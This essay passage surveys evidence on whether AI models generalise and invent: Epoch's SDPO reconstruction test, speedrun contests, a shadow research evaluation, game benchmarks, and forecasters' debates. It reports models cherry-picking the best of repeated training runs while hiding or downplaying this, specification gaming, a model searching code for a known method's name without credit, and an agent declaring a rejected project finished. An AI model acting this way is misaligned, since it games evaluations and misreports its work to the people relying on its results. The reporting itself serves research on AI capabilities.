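Neither system came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method gave 35% of it. But the method made training much slower, and when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of training time and left out gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 got 2%, according to Owen's full report (2026) under the same title, which amounts to no improvement. Sol had no answer to recall, and even its small gain apparently came from earlier methods it knew.

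Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best one. If ten identical runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of them will on average be 1.5 points above the true level, so a useless method can appear to help. The models' notes show that they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely.

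The comparison with people is limited because it uses a published success, SDPO, and leaves out research teams that used as many computing hours on ideas that failed. An average group of researchers with the same budget might also have scored well below 100%. The experiment also covers only one method, so the 15% is weak evidence of how well models would invent something else.

Epoch also tested newer models that came out while it was finishing the study. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its training data probably included the SDPO paper, and it searched the code it had been given for the name "SDPO", though it never credited the technique. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to reconstruct SDPO, but abandoned the attempt after several disappointing experiments.

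These models knew the method, so comparing their scores with those of Sol and Fable 5 doesn't show that models are becoming more inventive. Coverage would explain Astra's success. The failures are more informative, since neither model fully matched the original result despite knowing the idea. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the paper. Carrying out an idea is evidently a large part of the difficulty, so a lack of ideas doesn't fully explain Sol's poor score.

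### Smaller inventions

Contests to train a network as fast as possible require the same kind of invention on a smaller scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers have cut the time to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under 2, in 82 recorded steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were due to chance. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. Each 1% improvement had taken people about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500.

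The volunteer who maintains the contest thought about 70% of the models' ideas could go into the project in some form, but many were not very original. One low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 earned praise. The test is hard in one respect, because the models started from a record that people had already improved dozens of times, so the obvious ideas had been used.

A similar contest uses CIFAR10, the collection of small photographs. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had nothing to add to the best existing solution, so they worked from an older one. Most of their gains came from shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the photographs to between 9 and 9.75. Fable added new ideas to the best existing solution. Each score came from 200 runs, so the sort of luck that Fable 5 and Sol relied on in Epoch's test could have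 much less effect.

Opus 4.8 and Fable were only a few months apart, but Fable could do what was considered out of reach for Opus 4.8, at least on a problem where a full training run is quick and only clock time matters. The essay's title also refers to specification gaming, satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose, so people still had to inspect what Fable produced.

### Research questions without a set target

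Unlike Epoch's test, the one in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave the agents no score to improve. In what the team calls a shadow evaluation, well-resourced agents worked on the central questions of two strong research papers that were not yet public, and the papers' authors judged the results. Other projects have sent AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, but reviewers' decisions are erratic, and an acceptance doesn't show how many other papers were rejected first.

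The agents did all the engineering by themselves, which would have been remarkable two years earlier. But the authors rejected both results, which Kirgis and colleagues attributed mainly to a lack of creativity and judgement.

Some of the failures of judgement had little to do with science. R&D World, a trade publication, describes one agent that declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own automatic reviewer had rejected the work again. The agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours it could not use. Both agents could check their remaining time and money at any point.

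A repeat of one experiment gives fairly good evidence, though for one question only, that the scaffold did not cause the failures. The scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. Two-thirds of the coauthors surveyed before the experiment thought it might explain a failure, so the team repeated one experiment with a stronger version of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. Nearly all the same failures appeared.

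Judges who wrote the original paper know its question better than anyone, but they also know the answer they found and may be hard to convince that a different one is worth having. The study had only two questions, so one unlucky choice of question would make up half the evidence.

### An old game and its sequel

Games test models over many decisions and give a clear result. In *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game, the player climbs a tower while building a deck of cards to fight with. The route, the enemies and the cards on offer change every time. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of attempts at the basic difficulty.

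No model can win by replaying a list of moves, since it never gets the same tower twice. But each tower is still a new draw from a familiar distribution, like the sixth maze from the same generator. The game came out in 2019, and players have written guides to almost every card in it. A model that has read them starts with a lot of information about the game, and its achievement is applying that information through a long series of decisions.

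The guides can't explain the improvement, though, because they were already available six months earlier. Either the newer models got better at planning in general, or their developers trained them on games of this type. Epoch also found rapid improvement on the sequel, which is better evidence that the models can handle unfamiliar work because players have had less time to write about it. But the sequel keeps much of the original's design, so skill at one helps with the other. A game with unfamiliar rules and no written record would be a stricter test than either.

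### What the successes have in common

The results fit better with how easily and precisely a model can find out that it is wrong than with how novel the problem is. If novelty were the main obstacle, the Riemann hypothesis should have been the last of these problems to be solved and designing an evaluation for METR one of the first, but the reverse happened. Lean accepts or rejects each step of a proof, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. In Epoch's experiment, a single training run took hours of computing and gave a noisy score, and the models mistook lucky scores for progress or presented them as progress. The agents in the shadow evaluation had only an unreliable reviewer, and one stopped work after a negative review.

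This pattern has two possible causes, which are hard to separate. Quick checks help a model while it works, because it can try thousands of approaches and drop the bad ones. They also help developers train the model, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. Models can therefore correct themselves best in mathematics and programming, and they have probably had the most practice in those subjects too. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to test models on a subject that gives instant, exact feedback but that no company has trained them on.

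The comparison is also uneven. Epoch and Kirgis and colleagues chose their questions in advance and published the results. The famous theorems became news because a model had helped to prove them, and nobody has published a full list of the problems on which models made no headway. Ten proofs would be equally good evidence that models can go beyond what they have read whether they took twenty attempts or two thousand, but if they took two thousand, we should be much less confident that a model will solve the next unsolved problem.

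## The argument that broad enough training carries over to almost any task

The leading AI companies keep adding new kinds of checkable task to their models' training, in the hope that the models will also become good at work they have never practised. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes this as a bet. The companies expect that millions of such tasks, spread over thousands of training environments, will more or less produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do whatever people can. The argument behind the bet has four premises:

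1. Varied training favours general procedures over memorised solutions.
2. Developers can supply enough variety.
3. What models then learn includes general skills, such as planning, recovering from errors and learning within a session.
4. Those skills carry over to work that is long, hard to check or impossible to simulate.

If any of them fails, the system may still be very useful, but only for a limited range of tasks. The maze agent could train on unlimited mazes, become excellent at finding routes and still be no help in running a delivery company.

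### The case from GPT-1 and GPT-2

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended the argument at length in a February 2026 interview, which Patel published as *We are near the end of the exponential*. Amodei has held much the same view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients, mainly computing power, plenty of data from a broad distribution, long training, and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement however good the system becomes.

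Amodei's main evidence comes from OpenAI's early language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a collection of fiction, at a time when such datasets held about a billion words. Getting better at predicting fiction did little for a model's performance on other kinds of text. GPT-2, trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, began to generalise. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern. For instance, if 50 square metres cost 100,000 and 80 cost 160,000, it might price a 100-square-metre house somewhere near 200,000. The model was doing a rough linear regression, although it had not been trained on that exact problem.

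Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is developing the same way pretraining did. Companies started with maths competitions, went on to programming and are now adding many other tasks. Each doubling of training time raises scores by about the same number of points. On this view, the training environments only have to be varied enough for the model to generalise, as GPT-2 did. They don't have to cover every skill, just as pretraining text doesn't have to contain every sentence.

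Amodei also reports that models already generalise substantially from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it can't. This is the most important claim in the interview, and Amodei has access to unreleased models that outsiders don't see. But the interview includes no measurements to support the claim, and Amodei's company sells the models.

Amodei was 90% confident that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and thought there was about an even chance of it happening within one to three years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan. The rest was the possibility that models would master all the tasks whose results can be checked, but only some of those whose results can't, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

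### Whether variety made the difference

The toy experiments on task diversity support the premise that variety favours general procedures, at least within one family of tasks. The comparison between GPT-1 and GPT-2 is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-2 was also more than ten times as large. The web also contains most of the kinds of text researchers would test on. Recipes would be a new domain for a model trained on novels, but web training data includes thousands of them. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from training on text similar to the tests. The house prices are a better example because the model had to work out an answer for new numbers, although the web also contains many price lists.

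Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, draws a much less favourable conclusion from the same history. In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), he says that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem and generate variations on them.

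A supporter of broad training can accept this comparison and answer that the first student should have practised more subjects. In the interview, Patel raised both that possibility and the alternative of finding a method that learns more from each subject. Sutskever prefers the alternative but would not describe the method, saying only that the second student has "it".

Models with a huge stock of techniques, like the first student, have since done better than the comparison suggests, and have helped to prove famous theorems. Sutskever also mentioned a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. That was true of models in 2025, but coding results have improved a great deal since. The comparison is more accurate for research without a set target, where the agents of 2026 could do the engineering but lacked judgement.

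### How much of the world fits into training

An industry now supplies this variety of training tasks. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) puts the industry's size at about $10 billion and describes how it divides the economy into sectors and then into ever smaller parts, for example from finance to private equity to leveraged buyouts to cross-border buyouts. For each workflow, an expert designs a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy these environments by the thousand, and AI agents can do some of the work of building them, such as interviewing the expert.

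Having many environments doesn't guarantee the right kind of variety. Sutskever suspects that developers often design environments with public tests in mind, because they want good scores when they release a model. In that case, training would thoroughly cover tasks similar to the tests and leave out much of real work. Together with poor generalisation, this could explain why models did so much better on tests than in the economy.

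Patel objected in June that a task can be easy to check but hard to train on. A program can easily tell whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website, yet AI had progressed much more slowly at using computers than at programming. For a programming task, a developer can give a thousand agents copies of the same software and compare what they do, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same purchase on its website. Patel calls a domain "grindable" if developers can replay it many times from the same starting point. They can build copies of online shops and office software for this purpose, which takes a lot of labour now but should take less as AI gets better at programming.

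No such copy is available for starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result takes months or years, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed. Suppose a good speech raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. A learner that sees only who won would need about 5,000 elections with the speech and 5,000 without it for the expected difference to be twice the random error. Human campaigners manage with a handful of elections because they learn from much more than the result, including polls, conversations and what they know about people in general.

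Amodei would answer that nobody has to simulate elections if planning and judgement carry over from other tasks. This is a fair reply to the objection about variety, but it makes the whole argument depend more on transfer.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, bases a more basic objection on the big world hypothesis, which he developed with Khurram Javed. It holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Sutton and Javed now run Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that never stop learning. In August 2026 they discussed the hypothesis on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and called synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton argued that any simulation of an infinitely complex world is microscopic and that nobody can synthesise data for other people's minds,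 as quoted in The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'*.

More computing power may not solve this. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises Sutton and Javed's argument that the world becomes more complex as computing power grows. A trading program, for example, has to predict a market that includes everyone else's trading programs, which also improve. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) argues that an agent's environment must have more capacity than the agent, because the agent is part of it. The agent may therefore be unable to store the best fixed solution, so it should keep adjusting an approximate one.

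If the hypothesis is right, no fixed policy can be perfect, though some may still be good. Chess has far more positions than any network could store, yet networks with fixed weights beat every human player. But the rules of chess stay the same, while prices, laws and software change after a model's training ends. Sutton's objection is therefore strongest as a reason to keep learning during use. It would defeat the argument for broad training only if a model couldn't learn enough within a session from what it reads and tries.

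### Which skills the tasks teach

In Patel's account of the bet, the most valuable thing models learn from all these tasks is how to keep making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity. Amodei's best example of a general skill is learning on the job. A new engineer may need six months to learn a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context (the text it can take into account at once) and begin. Amodei says unfamiliarity with the code is not one of the main complaints about Anthropic's programming agent.

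Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of most of what a newcomer has to learn. A video editor, by contrast, spends months finding out what the audience and the boss like. Patel had tried using models to choose clips from transcripts and rated the results about seven out of ten, but he had no lasting way to help the models improve, as he could with an employee. Amodei expects a sufficiently capable model to learn the job by looking through past edits and audience comments and asking the staff questions. The model would need to know which questions to ask, which is one of the skills in dispute.

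Sutskever suggests that standard reinforcement learning may be slow to teach models to judge how well they are doing partway through a task. A model can work through thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing from the attempt until then. A teenager learning to drive, by contrast, notices at once when things are going badly. Researchers call such a running estimate of success a value function. In chess, a player with one could recognise that losing a piece was a mistake without waiting for the end of the game. Sutskever's objection is mainly about efficiency, since he thinks training can achieve the same results without a value function.

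The results on language-model agents suggest this premise is partly true. Habits such as checking one's work carried over to new subjects, but some skills learned in one environment were useless or harmful in the next.

### From checkable tasks to everything else

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner asks how many areas beyond maths and programming allow automatic grading, and how far improvement in the graded areas will carry over to the rest. Patel put a version of the second question to Amodei, suggesting that if models really generalise, it shouldn't matter so much whether a program can check a task, since people get better at both kinds. Amodei answered that transfer is a matter of degree and may stop before it covers everything.

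An earlier prediction of sweeping transfer had already failed. In 2023 Patel asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would amount to AGI. Sanderson expected the medal to be just another benchmark. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and when the two spoke again in *AI and the future of math* (June 2026), Patel acknowledged that Sanderson had been right. Models had improved in other ways too, but they had not suddenly become generally competent when they reached that standard.

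Long tasks are a separate difficulty. Amodei suggested that models do worse with very long contexts because developers may train them on short ones. If so, Patel argues, practice at office tasks may not prepare a model to build a business over many years, though Patel admits that this may read too much into the remark. The length of a text is different from the length of a plan, and Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem that companies can solve by training on them. In the experiments on length generalisation, small transformers extended easily to longer inputs on some tasks and failed on others, so there is no reason to expect the same result on every task.

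Companies could train directly on long tasks, but they would learn very little from each. If a model succeeds with probability *p* and training records only success or failure, the average information per attempt is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is at most 1 bit, when *p* is 0.5, and only 0.08 bits when *p* is 1%. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* applies this limit to tasks on which a model writes more than a million tokens, where the model gets less than 1 bit per million tokens. It estimates that reinforcement learning on such tasks yields around a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computation. A model trained on month-long projects would get at most one bit a month from each project.

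A company can run many projects at once and grade the intermediate steps, so the real rate can be higher. One bit about whether a whole strategy worked may also be more useful than one bit about the next word in a web page. Patel, writing about Sutton's views, says that animals learn far more from their surroundings than from the final reward, because they also learn to predict what they will see next. Even so, the calculation is a good reason to think that companies will have to rely on transfer from shorter tasks for most long work.

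Richens and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their theorem about world models. Training an agent to generalise across many real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of how the world works. No training data can fully supply such a model, so the agent will have to learn some of it while doing the tasks, and only as fast as it gets feedback from the world. A business may have to wait weeks to find out whether its customers like a new product, however quickly its AI thinks.

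Real office work offers an indirect test of transfer. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them, and finds that the gap between benchmark-based forecasts and results on actual work inside OpenAI grew between June and October 2026. Success on the real tasks also rose during this period, which suggests that transfer is slow rather than absent. A more direct test would train a model only on checkable tasks, then ask experts to judge plans, essays or designs from before and after the training without knowing which version produced them.

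### Slow learning in training and fast learning in use

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. The strongest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as much. Models also need more repetition in the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might work through a textbook exercise once or twice.

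Evolution could explain part of the gap, because people don't start from nothing. Amodei places pretraining between human evolution and learning within a lifetime. Patel objects that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes and large models are terabytes, so the genome has no room for the equivalent of trained weights. It could still contain a very good way of learning. Sutskever accepts that evolution may account for sight and movement, but doubts that it accounts for mathematics and programming, which are far too recent. If people learn those quickly too, they probably just have a better learning method.

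People also take in images, sounds and touch, which might bring their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel answers that people born blind or deaf miss much of this input and are no less intelligent.

Nor does it seem that larger models would close the gap. The standard Chinchilla formula for a language model's error is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, *E* is error that no model can remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. Suppose that a developer has divided a computing budget between size and data in the best way. Making the model infinitely large would remove the middle term, and the developer could then reach the same error with less data, by a factor of

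$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is a factor of about 8.5. That is tiny compared with the gap between models and people, although the formula applies only to current training methods, not to better ones.

All of this concerns learning during training, which a company pays for once before using the model in billions of sessions. If a training run cost $1 billion and the model served 10 billion sessions, training would add 10 cents to the cost of each. The inefficiency may therefore hardly matter for common tasks, but for uncommon ones the important factor is how quickly the trained model learns within a session.

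DeepMind's AdA showed that slow training can produce an agent that learns quickly, at least inside a simulated world. To show the same for a language model in ordinary work, an experimenter would have to give it a task that training can't have covered, such as a game with new rules, and record how its score changes with practice. Suppose one model wins 60% of its first rounds and 62% of its later ones, while another goes from 5% to 55%. The first has the better average, but only the second has clearly learned during the session. For comparison, people would have to play the same number of rounds. The experiment should also last as long as the job would, because a model's improvement may level off, as AdA's did.

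A long job also has to fit into the session. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, an employee working eight-hour days takes in about 2 million words in six months, a few times what a million-token context can hold. Images of a screen and the model's own reasoning would take up much more space. Patel adds that the next version of a model won't have what this one learned in a session unless that learning gets back into the weights. Amodei thought there was a good chance of solving this within a year or two, but he also thought companies could get most of the benefit without a solution.

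### How positions moved in late 2026

In June, Patel had left open whether AI systems that learn so inefficiently could solve the research problems that remain before AI can learn as humans do. By November, Patel thought they could. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that was at least most of a decade away.

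The main reason was the models' progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that models are much better at proving things than at asking deep questions. That is a serious limitation in mathematics, where the purpose is to understand, but AI companies mostly want to know what makes training work better. They can measure that, and they have made most of their progress without much theory. Patel also cites a researcher who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. AI now does this sort of search well in mathematics.

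Even after this change of mind, Patel doesn't believe that office tasks will teach a model to win elections. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published later that month, Patel still describes GPT-6 as narrow and worse than people at almost everything, saying it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do the job of Patel's video editor. In Patel's new account, general ability would come from automated AI researchers inventing better ways of learning, which would then work in every field.

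Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to measure, since a system can find ways to raise a badly chosen score. Patel answered that good general measures exist, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also cited a study, done with a Princeton student, that found better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. But the study covers only pretraining. Patel had stressed in an essay in June that each skill taught later in training takes hundreds of human experts, and automated researchers would have to do without them or find a substitute. Epoch's test is another reason for caution, because the models came nowhere near a recent human training method.

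Other forecasts moved in the same direction after METR reported that AI was greatly speeding up work inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved the median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of one arriving in 2027 is slightly below half.

On November 27, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo put the chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at 10–20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about what happens when AI systems improve AI research while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects progress to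 accelerate so much that limitations such as poor sample efficiency soon disappear. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that this process would continue for long.

All these people still disagree about whether skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to work that is long, hard to check or impossible to simulate. Amodei expects present methods to achieve most of this transfer. Patel and Kokotajlo expect AI systems that do research to invent methods for the rest, but Erdil doubts that they can do so within a few years from inside a data centre. Sutskever and Sutton think people first have to find a different way of learning.

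Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027. This won't help settle the dispute if the AI has to practise each game thousands of times. Learning an unfamiliar game in an afternoon would be much better evidence that a model can learn work its developers never simulated.
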